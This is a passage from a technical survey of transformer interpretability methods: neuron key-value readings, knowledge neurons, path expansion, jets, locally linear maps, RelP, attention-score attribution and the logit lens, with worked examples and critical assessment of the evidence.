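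The sum is exact only if it includes every neuron, and a short list of the most active ones can leave out most of the layer's output. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten most active neurons for each token in a middle layer. These accounted for 16 per cent of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Weighting each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before choosing the ten made no difference.

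### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the most influential reading of the neuron sum. It compares an MLP layer to a memory that stores pairs of vectors. Each neuron's input weights are a key, which determines how well the current text matches. Its output vector is a value, which the memory returns in proportion to the match. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) The algebra is nearly the same as in earlier "neural memories", which used a softmax where the MLP has a ReLU. The paper's new proposal was that each key detects a pattern in the text and its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

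They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random neurons in each layer, they computed the activation on every prefix (the first word or words) of every sentence in the training data. They gave the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly to graduate students in natural language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

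The students found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more were about meaning, such as texts about television shows. The test would have been stronger with more than one student per neuron and with random sets of sentences for comparison. It also covers only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels.

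The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix to rank the vocabulary, then checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so keys and values are clearly related in the upper layers, though the two tokens still differ for more than 96 per cent of neurons. The test was strict, since it used one example per neuron and a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

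The clearest cases fit the theory well. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of its 50 strongest examples, such as "owing in large". Geva and colleagues also selected the 100 output vectors that most strongly favoured their top token. For 46 of them, that token followed at least one of the corresponding neuron's 50 strongest examples.

The layer as a whole rarely behaves like a single lookup. On 4,000 new text prefixes, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active. In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of the prefixes, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its 4,096 neurons. This can easily happen when contributions are summed. If one neuron adds 3, 2 and 0 to three logits and another adds 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3, so the second token has the highest total although neither neuronადds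 the most to it. When the layer's top token did match a neuron's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold very common continuations, while other continuations need a combination of neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the input weights and output vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that many neurons write roughly along a direction that they detect. In the early and middle layers, these neurons tend to strengthen that direction, and in later layers they more often weaken it. Many of them may therefore adjust what is already in the stream instead of adding a new association, whereas the picture of a lookup suggests that a neuron detects one thing and writes another. But "roughly" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin could still meet the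 threshold.

### Do the neurons store knowledge?

Dai and colleagues (2022) later made the stronger claim that a fact such as Canada's capital being Ottawa is stored in a handful of "knowledge neurons", which they found by using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that these neurons store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

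Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the second neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to appear before plural nouns. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words occur together, not a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons changed few of BERT's decisions. In the largest change, the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the grammatical word fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent.

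Their other evidence concerns ROME, a method that changes facts in a model by editing its MLP weights. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made "lawyer" the model's answer for whom to see about a toothache, its answer for "tooth pain" was still "dentist".

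How much this proves depends on what counts as knowledge. A phone book contains information even though it doesn't help you find a name from a number, so the model may have stored something even if an edit works in only one direction. But an edit like that changes something narrower than a belief about Canada. The small effects of suppressing neurons are also ambiguous, because the rest of the model may compensate.

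Balogh's more specific objection concerns the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, where a search for knowledge neurons returned largely the same neurons for unrelated facts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons promote common function words and adjust a prediction that attention has already supplied. This is good evidence against fact storage in that layer, but Balogh accepts that MLPs in middle layers may promote correct answers.

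On the other side, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the success of editing methods as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models store facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), including Geva, studied 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For each one, they looked for the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that activated most strongly and consistently across prompts about it. For 99 per cent of the entities, this neuron was in one of the first six layers.

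When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12 per cent of its normal level, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed above 99 per cent. They report a similarly specific loss for 131 of the 200 neurons. They then replaced the name in each question with "X", set the stream at that position to an average over entities, and activated the named entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63 per cent of the questions that it could answer with the real name, compared with 2 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron.

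The Obama neuron also ranked first for most misspellings of the name, and the Paris neuron ranked first for the city's name in other languages. This partly answers the objection about synonyms, though the test used names and not reworded facts. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, so neurons do not always separate closely related entities. Multiplying by −3 is also a stronger intervention than removal, because it makes the neuron write the reverse of its usual output. Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63 per cent figure. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

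They describe these neurons as access points to facts that other parts of the model may hold, so their results are compatible with Niu and colleagues' claim that no single neuron contains a fact. The neurons write at the position of the name, which comes before the answer, so they affect the answer only indirectly.

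## Can indirect effects be written as a sum too?

Indirect effects can be written as a sum if we hold some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed or add a remainder for what the sum misses. Researchers want such a sum for cases like the Obama neuron in the last section, whose direct contribution to the answer's logit is zero. In a model with only attention layers and fixed attention weights, the sum is exact, and each term corresponds to one path from input to output. This doesn't hold for models with MLPs, which are nonlinear, and every method for handling them involves a tradeoff.

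### Multiplying out the layers

In the one-layer example without normalisation, suppose a second attention head replaces the MLP. It attends only to the current position and turns any vector $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$. It receives (3, 1), so it writes (−1, 3), as the MLP did. But the head is linear when its attention weights are fixed, so we can apply it separately to the embedding, (1, 0), and to the first head's output, (2, 1).

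| Path | Vector | Share of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding → output | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Embedding → head 1 → output | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Embedding → head 2 → output | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Embedding → head 1 → head 2 → output | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Sum | (2, 4) | 4 |

Direct logit attribution gives head 1 a share of 1, but the table shows that head 1 contributes another 2 through head 2, so removing it would lower A's lead by 3. The path shares add up to the lead, but shares per head no longer do. If we credit each head with every path that runs through it, both heads get 3, and the last path, which runs through both, is counted twice.

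Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. They write a two-layer attention-only model as a product with one factor per layer:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(I + \sum_{h_2} H_{h_2}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h_1} H_{h_1}\Big) W_E\, t$$

Here $t$ stands for the input tokens, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $I$ leaves the stream unchanged. $H_h$ is the whole operation of head $h$, which multiplies the stream at each position by $W_O^h W_V^h$ and mixes the positions according to the attention weights $A^h$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

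$$W_U W_E\, t + \sum_{h_1} W_U H_{h_1} W_E\, t + \sum_{h_2} W_U H_{h_2} W_E\, t + \sum_{h_1, h_2} W_U H_{h_2} H_{h_1} W_E\, t.$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each term in the last sum behaves like a head with attention weights $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call these combinations virtual attention heads.

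At every layer, a path can either skip the layer or go through one of its heads, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^L$ paths. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 23 trillion paths, even before we split them by source position.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer paths matter without listing them. They saved a model's attention weights and ran it again with those weights fixed, but kept the heads' outputs out of the stream. They then repeated the run several times, giving later layers the head outputs saved from the previous run, so that each run included paths through one more head. In the two-layer model they studied, the paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

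Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out some of the most important interactions. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models use "induction heads" to continue repeated text. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. It can do this only because a head in the first layer has added information to each position about the token before it. The first-layer head changes where the induction head attends, and no path in the expansion includes that effect.

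MLPs are the other obstacle. Their activation functions are nonlinear, so we cannot multiply them out as we did the heads. We can still expand the input to each neuron into paths, and each neuron in the last MLP layer affects the logits linearly, but the nonlinear function between these two steps prevents us from combining them into a single sum over paths. An expansion without MLPs leaves out about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

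### Paths plus a remainder

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, continue the expansion through nonlinear modules and put the error into an explicit remainder. Their tool is the jet, which is a Taylor polynomial cut off at degree $k$. The jet of a function $f$ at a base point $x_0$ is

$$J^k f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x_0)\,(x - x_0)^{\otimes j},$$

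where $D^j f$ is the $j$th derivative. With $k=0$ the jet is just the constant $f(x_0)$, and with $k=1$ it is a straight-line approximation.

Suppose a module $f$ receives the sum $\bar{x} = x_1 + \dots + x_N$ of earlier components' outputs. We can estimate $f(\bar{x})$ from each component's output in turn, then average the estimates with weights $w_i$ that add up to one:

$$f(\bar{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, J^k f(x_i)(\bar{x}) + \delta$$

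The remainder $\delta$ is by definition whatever is left, so the equation always holds. Repeating the step at every layer splits a network with $L$ blocks into $2^L$ paths and a remainder. Chen, Xu and colleagues prove that $\delta$ is small when every $x_i$ with a large weight is close to the full sum. In a transformer, a single component's output is usually far from the full stream, so this guarantees little. They also acknowledge that a higher $k$ does not necessarily make the remainder vanish.

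In the last section, a ReLU neuron received 2 from some components and −3 from another, for a total of −1 and an activation of 0. The first-order jet at 2 gives $2 - 3 = -1$, and the jet at −3 gives 0. Weighting the two jets equally gives an estimate of −0.5 and a remainder of 0.5, while putting all the weight on the jet at −3 makes the remainder zero. Chen, Xu and colleagues prove that a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU always has an exact first-order expansion, but the weights that make it exact depend on the input.

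To measure the remainder in real models, they took the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's. Over 100 sentences, the average similarities for two sizes of GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo 2.7B were mostly between 0.85 and 1. On the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", one expansion of GPT-Neo had a similarity of 0.993 and gave the same top token as the model at all eight positions.

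Cosine similarity can be badly misleading here. On the same phrase, a first-order expansion of GPT-2 had a similarity of 1.000, but its top token differed from the model's at seven of the eight positions. After the whole phrase, for instance, the model predicted "is" and the expansion predicted "Neural". This is probably because GPT-2's raw logits are all around −100, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein point out in their work on lookups. Two long lists of numbers near −100 have a cosine similarity close to 1, even if their highest entries are in different positions. The pairs (−100, −98) and (−98, −100) have a similarity of 0.9998 but rank the two tokens in opposite orders. Subtracting the average logit first, or comparing probabilities, would avoid this problem.

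For other uses, Chen, Xu and colleagues expect and accept a large remainder. Paths that skip attention depend only on the current token, so we can compute their logits for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. This gives a table of word pairs that these paths favour. For Llama-2-7B, the probability on a list of toxic pairs was 0.0345, and for the version trained as a chat assistant it was 0.0338, even though the score on a toxicity benchmark fell from 21 for the original to 0 for the chat model. They conclude that the training masks toxic knowledge instead of erasing it. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the training may have changed the parts of the computation that the table leaves out. But in another test, the chat model still produced toxic text on 84 per cent of the hardest prompts, compared with 88 per cent for the original.

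### An exact linear map for one input

There is a way to get an exact sum for a whole modern model, MLPs included, if we need it for only one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses the fact that each nonlinear step in these models multiplies its input by something that depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies the stream by $1/s$, attention multiplies the value vectors by the attention weights, and a gated MLP multiplies each neuron's linear input by its gate. If we record these multipliers during a run and treat them as constants, every step becomes linear. The final stream vector $y$ is then a sum over input tokens,

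$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i$ is a matrix that combines all the routes from that token to the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. The method needs models without bias terms, which include many current open ones.

Golden tested it on six model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The sum differed from the model's real output by about a millionth of the output's size in single precision and about a thousandth in half precision. The later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. Errors this small come from rounding, so the sum is otherwise exact.

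But the matrices are only valid for the input that produced them, and Golden notes that they fail even for nearby inputs. In Swish, for example, this happens because the linear map treats the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ that multiplies $z$, which changes with $z$, as a constant. The table compares this linear map with the ordinary gradient, which is the slope of the function at the starting point.

| Change in input | True change in Swish | Predicted by gradient | Predicted with fixed multiplier |
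|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.24 |
| −2 to 2 | 2.00 | −0.36 | 0.48 |

The fixed multiplier is exact when the input is set to zero, which is why the terms add up to the output. The gradient is more accurate for a small change. Neither estimates the change well when the input moves from −2 to 2, because the gate opens. In a full model, a different prompt changes thousands of gates, along with the attention weights and scales.

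Exactness on one input is also easy to achieve. For any non-zero vector $x$ and any vector $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / (x \cdot x)$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, but it contains no information about how a model got from one to the other. Golden's matrices come from the model's weights, so they could be informative, but we need evidence other than the small error to show that they are. Golden split them into their main input and output directions and decoded those as tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", a few directions dominated, and the main output directions included "most" and "one". The uninformative matrix above would produce much of this result too, because its only output direction is the prediction itself. Better evidence is that some directions in the models decoded to words about bridges and the Golden Gate, which were not the prediction.

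A later section covers a lens that averages ordinary gradients over many texts to get one map for all of them.

### Using fixed multipliers to predict interventions

Predicting what happens when we change a component is a stronger test of a linearised model. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of activation patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method but changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older method passes a prediction's score back through a network and is designed to keep the total constant.

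| Step | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The normalisation scale |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| GELU or Swish | The multiplier of the input |
| Product of a gate and a linear input | Half of the product |
| Matrix multiplication | Nothing, in the simplest version |

The rule for products prevents double counting. If a gate of 3 multiplies an input of 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for the gate and 6 for the input, which add up to 12. Halving both values makes their sum equal the output.

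Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts with the two names swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, of up to 7 billion parameters, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

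The Swish table suggests one reason for the gain. Swapping a name can change activations a lot, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes. Baroni and colleagues also found that removing LayerNorm did not clearly improve attribution patching, which suggests that most of the gain comes from rules other than the normalisation rule.

A correlation of 0.956 means that RelP's estimates are nearly proportional to the true effects, but the estimates could still be consistently too large or too small. The comparison also covers only one task. Another task was to find the learned features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. There, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients, which needs more compute because it averages gradients over several steps. A later section covers circuits of single neurons that researchers have built with RelP.

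### Why did a head attend there?

RelP and Golden's maps hold the attention weights constant, so they can trace what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 had the same limitation. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are separate models trained to produce the same outputs from learned features, only a few of which are active at once. With the attention weights frozen, the effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The graph's nodes are the features active on a prompt, and its edges are their effects on each other.

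According to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), these graphs are useless for many prompts because the information about attention is missing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right word to copy.

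Their solution is to split the attention score, which is the product of a query and a key before the softmax. The query and the key are both linear in the stream once the normalisation is fixed. If the stream at the query's position is a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key's position is a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j,$$

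up to a constant factor. There are also terms for the biases and for whatever part of the stream the features fail to reconstruct. It works like multiplying out $(2+1)(3-1)$, where the total of 6 splits into 6, −2, 3 and −1. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 terms.

These terms explain the score but not the attention weight, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at all the others. A position with a score of 6 gets almost all of the attention if the other scores are near 0, and almost none if another position has a score of 12. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones mattered.

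They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, as in path expansion. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders (models that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features) to find features in the residual stream after every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge that goes through attention is then a sum over the heads of one layer. However, effects through MLPs are no longer linear as they were with transcoders, so the MLP parts of the graph may hold for only one prompt.

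On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the scores came mainly from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most and removed the aunt-and-uncle features from their keys, without changing what the heads would copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to edit fewer than half as many heads for this when they froze the attention weights of all the others, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as in the self-repair experiments.

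Splitting the scores also revealed a mechanism that a graph with frozen attention could not have explained. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

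These experiments are good evidence for each mechanism because they change only the inputs that the split identified. But they cover a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not report an overall measure of how faithful their graphs are. Some steps also remain unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace how the model had computed that feature because of the reconstruction error.

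### One graph for keys, queries and values

Chen, Plaat and van Stein trace credit through attention scores without training a second model. They extend Geva and colleagues' view of an MLP as a lookup to attention, treating both as weighted sums of values. The weights are the activations in an MLP and the attention weights in an attention head.

UNPACK starts with each component's direct share of a logit and passes it backwards. It first divides a component's credit among the component's values, according to how much each one added to the output. It then passes each value's credit to the earlier components that produced the value or its weight. For an attention head, the credit is split equally among the keys, queries and value vectors. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens. The weights and the normalisation scales stay fixed as they were in the original run,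 so the method measures which components contributed to a weight but not how the weight would respond to a change.

The equal thirds are a choice, and so is the treatment of terms that nearly cancel. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4 to a score of 1. In an exact split of one unit of credit, they get 5 and −4 units. Over many layers such amplification grows too large, so UNPACK divides by at least 80 per cent of the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2 instead of 1. The components then get 0.69 and −0.56, so only 0.14 of the original unit is passed on and the sum is no longer exact. When Chen, Plaat and van Stein restored the exact sum by turning this limit off, the method's ranking of input tokens was little better than chance.

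They tested the method in three ways. They first tested whether the strength of the links between components predicts the damage from cutting them. They subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention modules, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's links and the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 among components in the same layer. This is good evidence for the individual links, but it doesn't test the paths, because the method computes these scores before it passes credit backwards.

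The second test replaced input token embeddings with zeros in 300 sentences, starting with either the most important or the least important tokens, and compared how fast the probability of GPT-2 Small's prediction fell. The average gap between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, −0.001 for a random order, and 0.049 to 0.084 for three other methods. The method that scored 0.084 gives a token the same importance whichever prediction is being explained. The test therefore shows that UNPACK finds influential tokens, but it gives little evidence that UNPACK explains why the model chose one word over another.

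The third test is the most relevant to indirect effects, because it compared whole routes with circuits that other researchers had found by intervention. In the indirect-object circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 act on the name movers' queries. When UNPACK ranked the heads that fed those queries, one of the four typically ranked first, and at least one appeared every time. Among the heads that fed the name movers' keys, their typical rank was tenth. The method therefore recovered both which heads interact and that they do so through queries rather than keys.

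To get these rankings, however, Chen, Plaat and van Stein had to leave out the first-layer heads, which received a lot of credit on every prompt. They compared the results with those on prompts where no name repeats, so the circuit has nothing to do. On these prompts, the known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer heads appeared about as often as before. They suggest that the first-layer heads act like a constant bias, in which case their credit would reflect a real effect that is unrelated to the task.

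This check requires a matching prompt without the task, which does not always exist. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had no such prompt for another known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They looked for four groups of components, and in three of them the highest-ranked member was typically at about rank 10. When they left out the embedding and everything in the first layer, the highest-ranked member of each group was in the top four.

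## What does a contribution say when it is read as words?

Most of the shares so far have been for tokens a researcher chose beforehand, such as "Paris" and "Rome". But multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often have a common theme. This method, called vocabulary projection, lets researchers guess what a vector does without choosing tokens in advance. The guesses tend to be most reliable near the output. In earlier layers, the guesses are often wrong or the tokens are unreadable, partly because the projection ignores what later modules do with the vector.

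### What researchers project

The best-known version, the logit lens, projects the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding:

$$\text{logit lens} = W_U\,N(x_\ell), \qquad \text{actual logits} = W_U\,N\Big(x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting to zero everything the later layers add.

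Projecting the output of one head or MLP on one input onto the vocabulary gives its direct logit attribution for every token. Researchers can also project fixed weights, such as a neuron's output vector, without running the model, but a negative activation reverses the resulting ranking of tokens.

The table applies each of these to the one-layer example without normalisation.

| Projected vector | Value | Score of A | Score of B |
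|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Stream after the attention head | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Final stream | (2, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| MLP's output on this input | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| Neuron 1's output vector | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Through the logit lens, the tokens start with equal logits, then A leads by 1 and finally by 4. Neuron 1's output vector puts A ahead by 1 before we multiply it by the neuron's activation of 2.

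With the normalisation scale fixed, the projection exactly measures a component's direct contribution. Treating the words as the vector's meaning, or as the model's prediction so far, also requires assuming that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Zhang and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. A model could break the assumption without losing any information. For example, if one layer rotated the stream from (3, 1) to (1, −3) and a later layer rotated it back, the logit lens would put B ahead by 3 between those layers.

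nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced the lens, suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so a layer can easily leave the coordinates alone. Training also usually penalises large weights, which encourages the model to spread its work over many small changes.

### A layer-by-layer readout

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. These are two of the positions:

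| Text so far ends in | Earlier top token | Later top token | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | "million" | a comma | "billion" |

In the first row, the model's guess changes from one plausible ending ("autoreceptor") to the right one. In the second, an intermediate layer's guess is closer to the truth than the final prediction. The early guesses after "GPT-3, an" include "enormous" and "massive", which suit GPT-3 but are not the next word.

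The very first layers often produced unrelated words such as "Garland". Later layers usually produced words of roughly the right type, and then better predictions. By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally output was often already near the top of the list.

Another example shows how much the lens can miss. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the word ranked low until the last few layers. The information was probably available at the first "plasma", where the word kept an unusually high rank and later attention heads could have copied it. *PatchLens* (2026) warns more generally that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that does.

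### Neurons that promote groups of words

The key-value study of MLPs described earlier compared each neuron's top token with the next word in the text and found few matches. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) instead looked for themes in each neuron's top 30 tokens. They drew ten random neurons from each layer of two models, for a total of 160 output vectors from the 16-layer Wikipedia model used in the earlier study and 120 from GPT-2 Small.

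Graduate students in natural language processing searched each list for patterns that covered at least four tokens, described each pattern and classified it as related to meaning, grammar or names. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers also projected whole MLP outputs and random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real output vectors. The table shows the share of top tokens that fit a pattern. The first two rows exclude patterns of function words and punctuation.

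| Projected vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's output vector | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole MLP output | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |

One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another's consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whom". These percentages count tokens, so they don't mean that 55 per cent of the neurons were interpretable. The random vectors are an important control because people can find patterns in almost any list. The kinds of pattern also differed. In GPT-2, 24.9 per cent of the real vectors' top tokens fit a pattern of meaning, compared with 4 per cent for random vectors.

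Whole MLP outputs were no more readable than random vectors unless function words and punctuation counted. This may be because a layer's output adds up the contributions of many neurons, and the sum's top tokens can lack a theme even when each neuron's top tokens share one. The result fits the earlier finding that a layer's top token is rarely the top token of any of its neurons.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLPs move a token into first place by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. In a larger GPT-2, they took the ten neurons with the longest terms in each layer. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the largest of the ten contributions to its logit averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, the largest averaged 4.0 and the mean of the ten was close to zero. They conclude that a token usually loses first place because another token's logit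 rises above its own. But raw logits have no meaningful zero point, so the evidence that nothing pushed the losing tokens down is weaker than it looks. In the last few layers, some neurons did strongly lower the leading token's logit.

To test the readings, they picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity score for their top tokens lowered it only to 52.7 per cent, so it mattered which words the neurons promoted. Language modelling became somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

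Geva and colleagues also used the most active neurons to predict when the Wikipedia model had reached its final answer. Stopping there skipped 20 per cent of the layers and gave the same answer as the full model 94 per cent of the time. But the prediction rule grouped neurons by the similarity of their output vectors and did not use the words, so its accuracy is little evidence that the words are right.

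### Projecting whole weight matrices

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all of a model's weight matrices. An attention head has two jobs, so it gets two tables of token pairs. If $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, then

$$u_w \cdot W_O W_V\, e_v$$

is the amount that the head adds to the logit of $w$ if it attends fully to $v$, and $(W_Q e_q)\cdot(W_K e_v)$ measures how strongly a query from token $q$ matches a key from token $v$. Both leave out normalisation and biases, and treat the stream at each position as if it still held only the token's embedding. For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers looked only at the highest-scoring pairs.

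"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" examines the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 Medium and reports heads whose top token pairs involve geography, gender, spelling, parts of speech or pieces of the same word. The published examples were chosen by hand, so we can't tell from them how many heads are readable. For MLPs, the paper projects each neuron's input weights and output vector onto the vocabulary and lists the top 100 tokens for each. In about 5 per cent of neurons, the two lists share at least 15 tokens, often on a topic such as months or organs of the body.

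Three experiments provide more systematic evidence. In the first, Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights. Many of the changes projected to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the weights that read from the stream but not for those that write to it, although projection is most clearly justified for the weights that write. The likely reason is that the trained model ended in a classifier instead of the unembedding matrix, so its last layers no longer had to write in directions that correspond to words.

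They also compared two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. After they projected the weights onto the vocabulary, each layer in one copy was most similar to the same layer in the other. Without projection, the matching looked random. So the copies had learned similar things in different coordinates, and the projection put them in shared coordinates where they could be compared.

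The final experiment used the vocabulary to translate the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into the coordinates of the smaller film-review classifier, with no further training. Three of eleven attempts reached about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and the other eight were not clearly better than guessing. The models share a vocabulary space to some extent, but it is not a dependable way to exchange information between models.

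### Where direct projection fails

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on some open models released after GPT-2, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top token was often the input token. nostalgebraist tried to make the lens work on GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, but this only partly succeeded.

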